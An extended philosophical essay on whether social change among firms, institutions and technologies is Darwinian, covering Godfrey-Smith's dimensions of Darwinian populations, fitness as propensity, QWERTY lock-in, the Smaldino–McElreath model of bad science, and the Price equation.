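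Hodgson, Knudsen and their co-authors claim that social change is literally Darwinian at an abstract level, so they would reject the word "metaphor". They also hold that their approach makes researchers pay more attention to history, because anyone who says that a population inherited something has to trace where it came from. Darwin wrote that he believed in "no fixed law of development", and generalized Darwinism likewise has no stages that every society must pass through.

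This answers the worry that evolutionary theory makes history follow a fixed schedule, but not the worry about power. To show that social evolution is often driven by change from outside a system, Hodgson and Knudsen cite the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which followed the arrival of American warships in Tokyo Bay, and the new institutions of Germany and Japan after the Allied occupation of 1945. But in Japan a victorious army occupied the country and had its constitution rewritten. There was no population of constitutions from which the fittest survived. If we count all the world's states as the population, the defeat of some and the spread of others' institutions begin to look like selection, but a historian who wants to know why Japan's constitution renounces war will still have to study the people who drafted it.

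### A population of one

Monopolies and state churches are hard cases for the argument because its conclusion is about populations. Suppose a chain buys all twenty bakeries in a town and head office orders every branch to make sourdough. The share of bakeries making sourdough rises to 100 percent without any difference in survival or copying between firms. Only one firm is left, so there are no differences in fitness between firms and there can be no selection among them.

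One way to find a population again is to look inside the firm. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that a firm's development can involve selection among its own habits and routines. If head office lets the branches keep their own recipes and each year closes the branch with the worst sales, there is selection among branches, although it is breeder selection because head office sets the criterion. The other way is to look at an earlier period or a wider area. The chain may have been able to buy the other bakeries because its routines worked better. If so, selection helps to explain how the monopoly arose, even if it explains little of what the monopoly did next.

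The Church of England shows what these moves can leave unexplained. Between 1534 and 1559 England's official church broke with Rome, rejoined it and broke with it again, following the wishes of successive monarchs. Looking inside the church, we could ask why some shrines had drawn more pilgrims than others, and selection might be a good answer. Looking across Europe, we could ask why Protestant states did better in some parts than in others, though with only a few dozen states it would be hard to tell selection from luck. Neither inquiry explains why England broke with Rome in 1534, because that explanation has to include Henry VIII, his marriage and his advisers.

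Hodgson and Knudsen would point out that a ruler's aims also have causes, including habits and beliefs with a history of their own. That is true, and historians of the Reformation have always looked for those causes. But selection's earlier role in forming Henry's dispositions doesn't make the break with Rome a case of selection among churches, so the three principles are not necessary in any useful sense in such cases. This doesn't refute the argument, which covers only population systems, but much of political history lies outside its scope.

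### What a checklist can do

If the critics are right about abstraction, generalized Darwinism is a list of questions to ask about social change. What are the members of the population? What varies among them, and what produces new variants? What passes from one to another, and how? Which of their properties affect how long they last or how often others copy them? The philosopher of science Reydon (2025) reaches a similar position through a different argument. He argues that researchers who carry evolutionary theory into other fields don't straightforwardly apply an accepted theory, and that the fields instead share a general style of thinking.

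A checklist can still be useful because it makes people say whether they are counting bakeries or recipes, and it turns vague disputes into answerable questions. Witt's dispute with Hodgson and Knudsen, for example, becomes a question of how much of an industry's change came from learning inside firms and how much came from some firms growing at the expense of others.

Generalized Darwinism doesn't determine which answer is right, and its questions may tempt people to find variation, selection and inheritance. For example, a researcher who brings these questions to the town might find varied bakeries, a few closures and an assistant who moved from one shop to another, and conclude that sourdough spread by selection. She could miss that the flour mill stopped stocking baker's yeast that spring, which may have led the bakeries to switch to sourdough.

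## Minimal and demanding conditions for selection

Surnames meet Lewontin's three conditions about as well as anything in society. They vary, children usually take one from a parent, and some families have more children than others. Over the centuries a few surnames have spread and many have disappeared, but a surname rarely affects how many children its bearers raise. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that Lewontin's later wording, which requires only that different variants leave different numbers of offspring, does not seem to distinguish an advantage from an accident.

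The conditions can also hold in a population that doesn't change. The chapter describes four individuals that reproduce asexually, two large and two small. One large individual has two large offspring and the other has one small offspring, while one small individual has one small offspring and the other has none. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and the large individuals have three offspring in total while the small ones have one. Yet the next generation also has two large and two small members. In Price's equation, with large counted as 2 and small as 1, the selection term is +0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25.

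Learning that firms or customs meet the conditions therefore tells us little. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that we can always define "Darwinian" to cover a given cultural case, and that the useful question is how much the description helps.

### What a selection explanation can claim

Someone who says that selection explains the town's sourdough may mean any of three things:

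1. Selection made sourdough more common.
2. Selection keeps sourdough common.
3. Selection produced the sourdough method, with its feeding schedule, long rise and hot oven, where no such method existed before.

The claim that selection made sourdough more common requires the fewest conditions. Bakeries have to differ in whether they make sourdough, and those that make it have to do better because of it. This can happen in a single year, without anyone copying anything, if customers start shopping once a week and the yeast bakeries close because their bread goes stale too soon.

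If some bakers abandon sourdough each year, keeping it common takes repeated selection, and the method must be passed on reliably enough for selection to make up the losses. Suppose that half the bakeries make sourdough, and that each year 5 percent of the sourdough bakers switch to yeast because the starter is a nuisance. The share falls from 50 to 47.5 percent. To restore it, sourdough bakeries would have to survive and attract imitators at a rate about 10.5 percent higher than yeast bakeries every year. If no baker ever changed methods and no bakery closed, habit rather than selection would explain why the share stayed at half.

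This kind of selection is easy to miss. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which individuals of medium height have the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short or tall. Each generation has the same distribution of heights as the last, because selection reduces the proportion of short and tall individuals as fast as inheritance increases it.

Explaining how the method arose at all is much harder. Godfrey-Smith's chapter distinguishes a "distribution explanation", which explains why some variants are common and others rare, from an "origin explanation", which explains how a population came to have any members of a certain kind. Selection seems to have no place in an origin explanation. The botanist Hugo de Vries wrote in 1906 that natural selection is "only a sieve", which acts after something else has produced the new form.

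When a feature takes several steps to build, selection affects which combinations of changes are likely to appear, even though it doesn't cause the changes themselves. Suppose a feature requires change A and then change B, and B occurs in one copy out of a thousand. While only one member has A, B will probably never occur in its line. Once selection has spread A so widely that members with A make a thousand copies per generation, about one copy per generation will have both.

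Selection can build a complex trait step by step only if each step is useful on its own and is copied accurately enough to last until the next one arrives. The population must also keep producing new members. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that the link between a trait and reproduction must persist through many rounds, and that births must be frequent enough to make up a significant part of the population. He thinks corporations fail this test. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a company four or five spin-offs later would hardly resemble the original. On his account, people design the complex features of corporations, and bankruptcy adds only a little sorting.

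### Godfrey-Smith's dimensions

Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It starts from a minimal definition, which Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes in full. A Darwinian population is a collection of causally connected things that vary in character, where the variation leads to differences in how much or how quickly they reproduce, and where offspring inherit the variation to some extent. The book then grades these populations along several dimensions, including these five:

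- Fidelity of inheritance is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, copying errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them.
- Abundance of variation is how many different forms the population contains and goes on producing.
- Competitive interaction is how far one member's success in reproducing comes at the expense of the others.
- Smoothness is how far small changes in a member make only small differences to its fitness. If it is low, a population gets stuck with a poor design because every route to a better one passes through something worse.
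- Dependence on intrinsic character is how far differences in success come from the members' own properties and not from luck or location.

Populations that score high on most of these conditions are paradigm cases, and selection can explain the origin of their traits. In populations with more mixed scores, selection can explain only how traits are distributed.

Lewontin's conditions for selection do not include competition. But when bacteria have unlimited food, and so do not compete for it, a slower-growing strain only becomes a smaller share of the population and never disappears. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is one of the core attributes of paradigm Darwinian populations.

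*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book of the same title, discusses the cells of the human body as a case of success by location. Cells that give rise to eggs or sperm can have descendants after the person dies, and liver cells can't, because of where they are in the body. Body cells also no longer compete as their single-celled ancestors did, except when they turn cancerous. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of change "de-Darwinizing". Something similar would happen to the twenty bakeries if one chain bought them, fixed their recipes and pooled their profits.

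### Bacteria, restaurants, constitutions and programming languages

The behavioral scientist Daniel Nettle sees the variety of cultural cases as the real obstacle to a single Darwinian theory of culture. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), he observes that these cases resemble the genetic case to very different degrees. Godfrey-Smith's dimensions let us say where each case resembles the genetic one and where it differs. The placings below are rough judgments.

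| | Bacteria under an antibiotic | Restaurants in a city | National constitutions | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | Very high | High for branches, low for imitators | High for wording, low for practice | Exact for copies, loose for new languages |
| Abundance of variation | High | High | Low | Fairly high |
| Competitive interaction | High | High | Low | Fairly high |
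| Smoothness | Fairly high | Middling | Low | Fairly low |
| Dependence on intrinsic character | High | Middling | Low | Middling |

Bacteria copy their DNA very accurately. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, which applies Godfrey-Smith's dimensions to AI systems, gives the basic error rate of DNA copying as one letter in 100,000 and says that proofreading and repair reduce it at least a hundredfold. A flask can hold billions of cells, so it will still contain plenty of mutants. An antibiotic kills most susceptible cells, and the survivors take over the food. Resistance can build up gradually, because several changes to one enzyme may each raise the dose a cell can stand. A few susceptible cells survive because the drug doesn't reach them, but survival depends mostly on a cell's own genes. Selection can explain why resistance spreads, why it stays common while the drug is in use,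 and how an enzyme that makes cells highly resistant came to exist.

Restaurants vary widely and compete for diners, cooks and sites. A chain's branches copy one another closely, but a cook who leaves to open her own restaurant keeps some of the old dishes and habits and changes the rest. A small rise in lunch prices loses a few customers, whereas one outbreak of food poisoning can close a restaurant. Good cooking helps a restaurant survive, but so does being on a street without roadworks. Selection might well explain why takeaway counters became common in a city. But it is a poor explanation of how conveyor-belt sushi arose, since the restaurant owner Yoshiaki Shiraishi got the idea in the 1950s from the conveyors in a brewery.

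Constitutions barely qualify as a Darwinian population. According to *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, the members of such a population must affect one another's fitness, but the survival of Portugal's constitution does not make Norway's less likely to survive. There are only about two hundred countries, and most of them seldom write a new constitution. Drafters can copy a clause word for word, but a guarantee of independent courts means little where the president can dismiss judges at will. Deleting the few words that limit a president to two terms may matter more than rewriting a whole chapter on culture. Many constitutions also fall to coups and invasions that have little to do with their text. Selection could still have made a feature more common, for example if drafters adopted constitutional courts because these had worked elsewhere, but showing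 this would take evidence of the drafters' reasons.

Every copy of a given version of a programming language is exact, but new languages borrow loosely from older ones. Java and JavaScript both use C's curly braces but differ from C in much else. Languages compete for programmers' time, though many programmers use several. Small changes to a language can break existing programs. When Python 3 came out in 2008, it could not run many programs written for Python 2, and Python's maintainers supported the old version until 2020. JavaScript succeeded in large part because Netscape built it into its web browser and other browser makers followed. If programmers take more readily to languages that look familiar, selection may explain why curly braces spread and remain common, but a whole language is mostly the work of its designers.

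### Selection without reproduction

Godfrey-Smith's definition requires reproduction, but constitutions and restaurants often have no clear offspring. In his 2007 paper he considered a population in which nobody reproduces and one type dies of disease faster than the other. He was inclined to call this only part of a process of natural selection, and he thought it an empty question how small a part can still count as natural selection. Dennett objects that Godfrey-Smith's book pays too little attention to the gradient between differential replication and differential persistence, which he thinks matters at the origins of both life and culture.

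The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard goes further and argues that fitness should be defined in terms of persistence. His main example is the quaking aspen, a tree that sends out underground runners from which new trunks grow. What looks like a forest can be one organism thousands of years old, and the largest may cover more than 100 acres. The aspen takes over ground faster than its rivals by growing instead of reproducing.

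Papale accepts that differences in persistence can change the make-up of a population but denies that the aspen shows evolution without reproduction. New trunks grow from old ones with slight variations, which they pass on, so the grove is a population of reproducing trunks. If a population's members neither reproduced nor were replaced, selection could explain which members disappeared first, but the population would probably die out before useful changes could accumulate.

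Papale separates reproduction from its effects on a population. In its minimal form, selection needs variation that affects fitness and what he calls memory, meaning that the mix of types at one time depends on the mix before it. To produce adaptations, the population also needs regeneration to maintain its numbers. Parents can supply both memory and regeneration. The philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau had imagined another way to supply them, a machine that synthesizes bacteria, tests them, records which did best and makes the next batch accordingly. Improvements accumulate even though no bacterium in the new batch has a parent.

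Ford Doolittle and his colleagues reach a similar view by considering the microbes that live in and on animals. An animal may get its microbes from many sources, so the animal and its microbes together have too many parents to form a lineage. Doolittle's slogan, "It's the song not the singer," means that a process such as a chemical cycle can persist while the microbes that carry it out are replaced. A yearly fair can likewise continue as its traders change.

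The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, Zhang and Li (2025) point out that defenders of reproduction generally accept that persistence alone can produce weak selection, but dispute whether complex adaptations can arise without lines of parents and offspring. Zhang and Li think none of the biological examples shows that they can. Prions, for instance, do have parents, because an existing prion makes a normal protein misfold into its own shape. Zhang and Li leave open whether cultural evolution needs such lineages. Biologists are still extending the idea of persistence. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) discuss tumors and prebiotic chemical networks as systems that persist without clear reproduction.

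### Institutions that have no offspring

In a hypothetical population of a hundred monasteries, fifty live on rents from land, fifty live on alms, and none ever founds another. Two centuries later, thirty of the landed monasteries and ten of the others are left, so the share with land has risen from 50 to 75 percent. If rents helped the landed monasteries survive bad harvests, selection explains the rise. It doesn't explain why any monastery owned land, and selection can't go on for long, because only forty monasteries remain and each round leaves fewer.

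Yudkowsky compares the winnowing of corporations to that of stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be there when we look up, so the stars we see are disproportionately ones that last. But whatever made a star last doesn't pass to later stars, so we shouldn't expect astronomers to find intricate mechanisms that keep stars burning. New stars do form partly from the debris of old ones, but the longest-lived stars are the small ones, and a new star doesn't inherit its size from the stars whose debris it contains.

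As with the stars, the monasteries' age is some evidence that they had a feature that helped them survive, or that they were lucky, but not that selection shaped the details of their rules. A monastery can improve its rules, but that change happens within a single member of the population and needs a different explanation.

Unlike stars, institutions can be founded by people who have studied older ones. The University of Chicago, which opened in 1892, combined an undergraduate college on the English pattern with research on the German one. It had no single parent, so it would be hard to fit into a theory that requires lineages. Papale's looser condition suits such cases better, because it depends on whether features that helped older universities last were more likely than others to reach new ones. To show this, a historian would need evidence of why the founders chose what they did. If they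 copied Oxford because it was famous, gowns and Latin graces would have spread as readily as the features that had kept Oxford going.

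## What fitness means for firms, institutions and technologies

If "fit" only means that something survived or spread, then saying that a practice spread because it was fit explains nothing. Critics of Darwin's theory have objected that "survival of the fittest" just means "survival of those that survive", which would be true whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fitness accepts that the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what "fitness" means. Explanations of social change are at least as vulnerable to this objection, because people often judge a firm or a law by how well it has done. For example, someone who lists the habits of twenty successful companies and says those habits caused the success has used the outcome to identify the cause.

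### Fitness as a propensity

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed the best-known account of fitness in the philosophy of biology. They argued that fitness is a propensity, a tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment that an organism has because of its physical properties. A glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it. Similarly, identical twins can be equally fit even if lightning kills one of them before she has children, and two bakeries with the same bread, costs and rent are equally fit even if one burns down. If fitness were just the number of survivors or offspring, we couldn't say that the burned bakery was unlucky rather than less fit, or distinguish selection from drift.

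This answer helps only if we can estimate the propensity without looking at the outcome we want to explain. For a bakery, we can look at properties we expect to affect its survival, such as the cost of a loaf, the number of days it keeps and the size of the cash reserve. A bakery with three months' costs in the bank can survive a broken oven that would close one with almost no reserve. We can also look at other bakeries. If 4 percent of sourdough bakeries and 9 percent of yeast bakeries close each year in the neighboring towns, we can predict that yeast bakeries will close more often in this town too, before counting its closures. Either estimate can turn out wrong, so the explanation is not a tautology.

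It is usually easier to estimate the fitness of a trait than that of an individual member of a population. A single bakery has only one history, and its outcome may depend on a fire or an illness. Across two hundred sourdough bakeries, such accidents largely average out, provided they are no more or less common than among the bakeries used for comparison.

As some philosophers point out, the propensity account doesn't make the general principle testable, since "fitter things tend to do better" is still close to a definition. But nobody needs to test that principle. Researchers can test particular claims, for example that in towns where people shop once a week, bakeries whose bread keeps for a week close less often than other bakeries.

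### Two bakeries and four measures

If fitness is a propensity, it must be a propensity to do something, and for firms there are several candidates. Suppose two bakeries open in the same year, each with 5 percent of a town's bread sales. The Corner Bakery owns its building and has no debts. The Station Bakery borrows heavily to open branches, closes in its eighth year, and leaves behind a staff who know how to run a bakery.

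| Measure | Corner Bakery | Station Bakery | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to year 20 | Still open | Closed in year 8 | Corner |
| Market share, start to year 6 | 5% to 5% | 5% to 20% | Station |
| Total profit, first eight years | $320,000 | Loss of $300,000 | Corner |
| New bakeries started by former staff | None | Five | Station |

Which bakery is fitter depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the town has so many old family bakeries, we should measure survival. To explain what bread people eat, we should measure market share. To explain why most of the town's bakers now use the Station Bakery's methods, we should count spin-offs and imitators.

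Unlike the other three, profit doesn't by itself change the make-up of the population, because an owner may spend it on something other than expanding the business. Profit is better treated as an estimate of fitness, since it often comes before growth and a lack of it often comes before closure.

Fairchild Semiconductor is a well-known firm of the same kind as the Station Bakery. Eight scientists and engineers founded it in California in 1957. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left to start Intel in 1968, and Jerry Sanders and several colleagues left to start AMD the following year. Fairchild lost ground, and the oil-services company Schlumberger bought its parent in 1979. A study that counted only surviving independent firms would record Fairchild as a failure, although its former staff took its ways of working to much of the industry.

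### Productivity or profitability

Economists often assume that competition favors productive firms. *Firm Dynamics and Productivity* describes it as a common finding that the more productive firms in an industry are more likely to survive and grow, but adds that researchers measure productivity in different ways. The choice of measure matters because many data sets record a plant's sales in dollars rather than the quantity it makes. Suppose one bakery makes 200 loaves a day and sells them at $2 each, while another with the same staff and ovens makes 160 and sells them at $3. The first is more productive measured in loaves, but the second is more productive measured in revenue ($480 against $400).

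Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of technical efficiency and demand on survival by studying industries where they could see both quantities and prices. They used more than 17,000 plant records from the US Census of Manufactures from 1977 to 1997, covering eleven products that differ little from plant to plant, such as white bread, ready-mixed concrete, block ice and gasoline. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less (the correlation was about −0.54), whereas plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier studies based on revenue had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand, and had understated both. Comparing plants that charged similar prices raised the estimated effect of physical productivity on survival by about half.

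Demand, meaning how much customers buy from a plant at a given price, mattered more for survival than efficiency did. So the market selected for profitability, which depends on both. A firm's survival is therefore weaker evidence of its efficiency than readers of Friedman's argument about profit-seeking might assume. Demand for a bakery's bread may be high because the bread is good, but also because the bakery is next to the station or because customers have been going there for thirty years. In later work the same economists found that young plants were about as efficient as established ones but had much weaker demand, and that this gap closed very slowly. A new bakery could therefore be more efficient than its competitors and still close because too few people had heard of it.

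These results cover plants in one country that make near-identical goods. Demand may matter even more where products differ, as they do among restaurants, but the census data can't show that.

### Institutions that lose people, attract them or find imitators

Institutions have no market share or profit. A form of government or a property law can do badly because the society that has it dies out, or do well because people move to that society or because other societies copy it. Measuring fitness by survival, migration or copying can also give conflicting results.

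Soviet central planning, for example, would have looked fit to a researcher who measured imitation in 1975 and unfit to one who measured survival in 1995. Judged by migration, planning was doing badly. Between 1949 and 1961, when the Berlin Wall went up, more than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West, and far fewer moved the other way. Judged by imitation, it was doing very well, since governments on four continents had adopted some version of it by the late 1970s. In 1991 the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and most of the imitators had given up central planning by the end of the decade.

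The death of a society is a poor measure of fitness for most institutions, because an institution can usually end without the society dying. Russians went on living in Russia after 1991 under different economic rules. Whole societies also rarely die out or break up, which limits how fast this kind of selection can work.

Migration raises the number of people living under an institution, whatever their reasons for moving. Foreigners make up well over 80 percent of the population of the United Arab Emirates. Most came for wages, which the country can pay partly because of its oil, and presumably few came for the sponsorship rules that tied a worker's residence permit to an employer. Millions of people came to live under these rules, but that isn't evidence that anyone preferred them. To show that an institution attracts people, we would need to compare countries with similar wages and different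 rules.

Imitation seems to be better evidence that something about the institution made the difference, but some copying is forced. The Soviet army was in Poland and Hungary when those countries adopted central planning, so their adoption of it is much weaker evidence of its appeal than Cuba's is. Even those who copy freely may be mistaken about how well the original works.

### QWERTY and adoption share

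For technologies, the usual measure of fitness is adoption share, the proportion of users who have the technology. The QWERTY keyboard has had nearly all the English-speaking market for more than a century. Since the economic historian Paul David published "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" in 1985, scholars have disputed whether its market share shows that it is a good keyboard.

David argued that QWERTY won through early luck and then stayed because typists had learned it, employers bought machines typists could use, and new typists learned on the machines employers had. He contrasted it with the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that Dvorak's layout was so much faster that retraining a group of typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

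The economist Brian Arthur described the general mechanism in 1989. In a simple version of his model, half the buyers prefer layout A by ten points, half prefer B by ten points, and each existing user of a layout adds one point to its value for the next buyer. Buyers arrive in random order and choose the layout they prefer as long as neither leads by more than ten users. Once A leads by eleven, buyers who prefer B also choose A, so A gets every later sale. Arthur showed that one layout must eventually take over and that the random order of arrival determines which, so two towns with the same kinds of buyers can end up with different keyboards.

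"The Fable of the Keys" (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, challenged David's example. They found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak, then a Navy officer, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, QWERTY typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed about a month of daily practice to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, those on Dvorak's layout improved less. Dvorak's supporters have accused that study of bias too, but later ergonomic studies generally found that his layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

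Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards. David's argument depended on QWERTY having beaten a much better rival, and the evidence that such a rival existed is weak. Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism doesn't refute Arthur's model, which shows only that lock-in to a worse technology is possible.

QWERTY's market share could not settle this debate, because nobody disputed it. The two sides needed typing tests, which measure a keyboard's quality independently of how many people use it. But in a country full of trained QWERTY typists, QWERTY was the fitter layout even if David was right about speed, because most buyers had good reason to choose it. In Arthur's model, a layout's fitness depends on how many people already use it. A claim that a technology spread because of its design therefore needs evidence from before it had a lead, or from buyers who were unaffected by other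 people's choices.

### Practices that harm their carriers

The typewriter has almost disappeared, but its keyboard layout is on billions of computers and phones. A practice or design can thus fare differently from its carrier, the firm, person or machine that has it. A routine can become more common because the firms that have it keep using it or because other firms copy it. Hodgson and Knudsen count both as selection, but only the first depends on the firm staying in business.

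A practice can therefore spread while harming the firms that adopt it. Suppose some bakeries offer free delivery, and their drivers cost more than the extra sales bring in. Each year 20 percent of the bakeries with delivery close, compared with 10 percent of the others. But owners can see that their rivals deliver and can't see their accounts, so for every 100 bakeries with delivery, another 30 adopt it each year. The number offering free delivery grows by 10 percent a year even though delivery doubles the closure rate. This growth must eventually end, because bakeries without delivery will run out.

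Smoking spread among people in much the same way. Lifelong smokers die about ten years earlier on average than people who have never smoked, but most of those deaths come decades after the smokers' friends and children have taken up the habit.

The conflict depends on how the practice spreads. If bakeries passed on free delivery only by opening branches, those offering it would close more often and have fewer branches, and the practice would die out. Once unrelated bakeries can copy it, its spread no longer depends on their success. The reverse also happens, as when a baker keeps an excellent recipe secret. She may do very well from it, but it will spread much less than if she had taught it to her rivals.

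### Laboratories that publish more and find out less

The best-known model of a harmful practice spreading by selection comes from Smaldino and McElreath (2016), *The natural selection of bad science*, which simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish the results. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power, which is the probability that it detects a true effect, and an effort level from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer.

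At every step the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten more, and the one with the most accumulated credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small random changes. No laboratory cheats, and none changes its methods to get ahead. The process is variational because the mix of methods changes only as some laboratories replace others.

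In Smaldino and McElreath's model, all laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When power was held constant and effort could vary, effort fell until false discoveries filled the literature. By the model's formulas, a laboratory with an effort of 75 begins a study on about 62 percent of time steps. About 12.5 percent of its studies give a positive result, the only kind it can publish for a new hypothesis. It publishes 0.078 papers per step, and 36 percent of them are false. A laboratory with the minimum effort of 1 begins a study on every step and has a false-positive rate of 67 percent. It publishes 0.68 papers per step, almost nine times as many, and 88 percent of them are false.

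The careless laboratory also publishes more true results than the careful one, 0.08 per step against 0.05, because in the model it takes less care without losing statistical power. The damage comes from the 0.6 false papers it also publishes per step, which readers can't tell apart from the true ones. In real laboratories carelessness probably also makes true effects harder to detect, so the advantage in the model may be too large.

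Smaldino and McElreath tested whether repeating published experiments would stop the decline in effort. They assumed that journals published every replication, and that a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what the original paper had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Unless other laboratories check every published study several times, some careless laboratories are not caught, and these publish the most papers and have the most successors.

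*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the model, which Kohrt began from the published description without looking at the original code. The rebuild reproduced all but one of the main results. The exception came from a coding error that had kept laboratories from acting on their own inherited replication rates. With the error corrected, replications rose to nearly 100 percent of all studies after about 730,000 steps, because they were certain to be published, although each earned only half the credit of a new finding. Laboratories did these replications carelessly. Once effort had fallen so far that most tests of new hypotheses came out positive, those tests earned more credit than replications, and replication declined again. The original conclusion that effort falls still held.

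Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four, and power had not risen despite decades of complaints. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and their caution is justified, because selection for quick, small studies would keep power flat, but so would a lack of money for large ones.

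Researchers could also adopt poor methods on purpose. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* describes a model by Higginson and Munafò in which research groups benefit most from seeking new results with studies of only 10 to 40 percent power. If researchers work this out and act on it, the change is transformational. Published studies would show low power under either account, so telling the two apart would require records of where researchers learned their methods and whether they later changed them.

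In the model, low effort benefits the laboratories that practice it but harms everyone who relies on the literature. Free delivery, by contrast, harms the bakeries themselves. A sentence such as "selection favors poor methods" can obscure who is harmed.

### The length of the period

How two firms compare can also depend on the period over which we measure their growth. Suppose a cautious bakery grows by 10 percent every year, while a bold one grows by 60 percent in a good year and shrinks by 40 percent in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. Over a single year their expected growth is the same. But after one good year and one bad year, the cautious bakery's sales are up 21 percent and the bold one's are down 4 percent (1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96). Over twenty years the cautious bakery grows more than sixfold and most bold bakeries shrink, although a few grow so large that the average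 for the bold ones is just as high. Philosophers of biology have raised the same problem with defining fitness as an expected number of offspring, and have asked why it should be measured over one generation.

A selection explanation therefore has to specify whose fitness it means and over what period. Anyone who measures selection by the covariance between a trait and relative fitness has to make both choices before calculating it. "Free delivery spread among bakeries because it was fit" specifies neither. A usable version would be that between 2010 and 2015 more bakeries adopted free delivery than dropped it or closed while still offering it, because rivals could see the vans. It would add that bakeries offering free delivery closed twice as often as the rest in that period.

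## How strongly markets select among firms

Few managers know their costs and customers well enough to work out how to maximize profit, so economists who assume that firms maximize profit often rely on Friedman's argument that only firms that act as if they maximize it survive competition. His argument is a good selection explanation to test because governments and data companies keep better records of firms than of most other social populations.

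### From positive profits to maximum profits

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that "maximize profit" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results and nobody knows which will occur. To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, which it can earn by doing better than its actual competitors, however poor they are. This is a weaker claim than the one people usually credit to him.

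Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might praise their foresight. In his economic example, wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per machine now have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labor even though no firm adjusted.

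Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that even if habit or chance determines what a business does, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" when its behavior is consistent with maximizing returns, and will lose resources otherwise. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, calls this the extreme form of the argument and notes that Alchian expected surviving firms to be better than their competitors, not necessarily optimal. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) observes that evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization now both claim Alchian's paper for their side.

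Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Friedman had not established the conditions his conclusion needs. Successful firms must grow, and they must keep behaving in the way that made them successful, even as they expand.

Random chance, which Friedman allowed as a cause of behavior, fails the condition of stability. Suppose that bakeries with sensible prices grow by 10 percent a year, bakeries with foolish prices shrink by 10 percent, and each kind starts with half the market. If bakers stick to their pricing, sensible pricing has 55 percent of the market after one year and 88 percent after ten. If every baker instead tosses a coin each January to choose a pricing method, sensible pricing will still have about half the market after ten years, because only about half of the bakers who grew by pricing sensibly one year will do so the next.

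The growth condition fails when owners spend their profits instead of expanding. Even where both conditions hold, competition can favor only behavior that somebody has tried, as Alchian stressed. It also tests firms only under circumstances that occur. A bakery may have the ideal recipe while flour is cheap but respond badly when the price doubles. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) extended Winter's critique to the question of what "maximizing" means.

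### The Price equation

George Price's equation, which separates selection from transmission change, takes only a few steps to derive.

Give each member of a population a value z for some trait, such as output per worker, and let w be its fitness, here the factor by which it grows over a period. Write Z for the average trait and W for the average fitness, weighting members by their size at the start. A member that grows faster than average gains share, so each member's share at the end is its old share multiplied by w/W. Its trait is now z + Δz, where Δz is the change within that member. The new average trait is therefore the average of w(z + Δz), divided by W. Subtracting the old average, Z, gives:

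ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w Δz)/W

E stands for the average over members, weighted by their starting size. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, equals E(wz) − WZ and is positive when members with high values of the trait tend to grow faster. The average trait, Z, changes by this covariance plus the fitness-weighted average transmission change, both divided by average fitness, W. The covariance term measures selection intensity. The equation divides by W because only relative growth changes the mix. If every firm's fitness doubled, the covariance and W would both double, leaving the effect of selection unchanged.

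Suppose four firms each employ a quarter of an industry's workers. Over a year, some grow, and each learns to produce 0.3 more units per worker.

| Firm | Units per worker at the start | Growth factor | Share of workers at the end | Units per worker at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 8.3 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 25% | 10.3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 25% | 10.3 |
| D | 12 | 1.1 | 27.5% | 12.3 |

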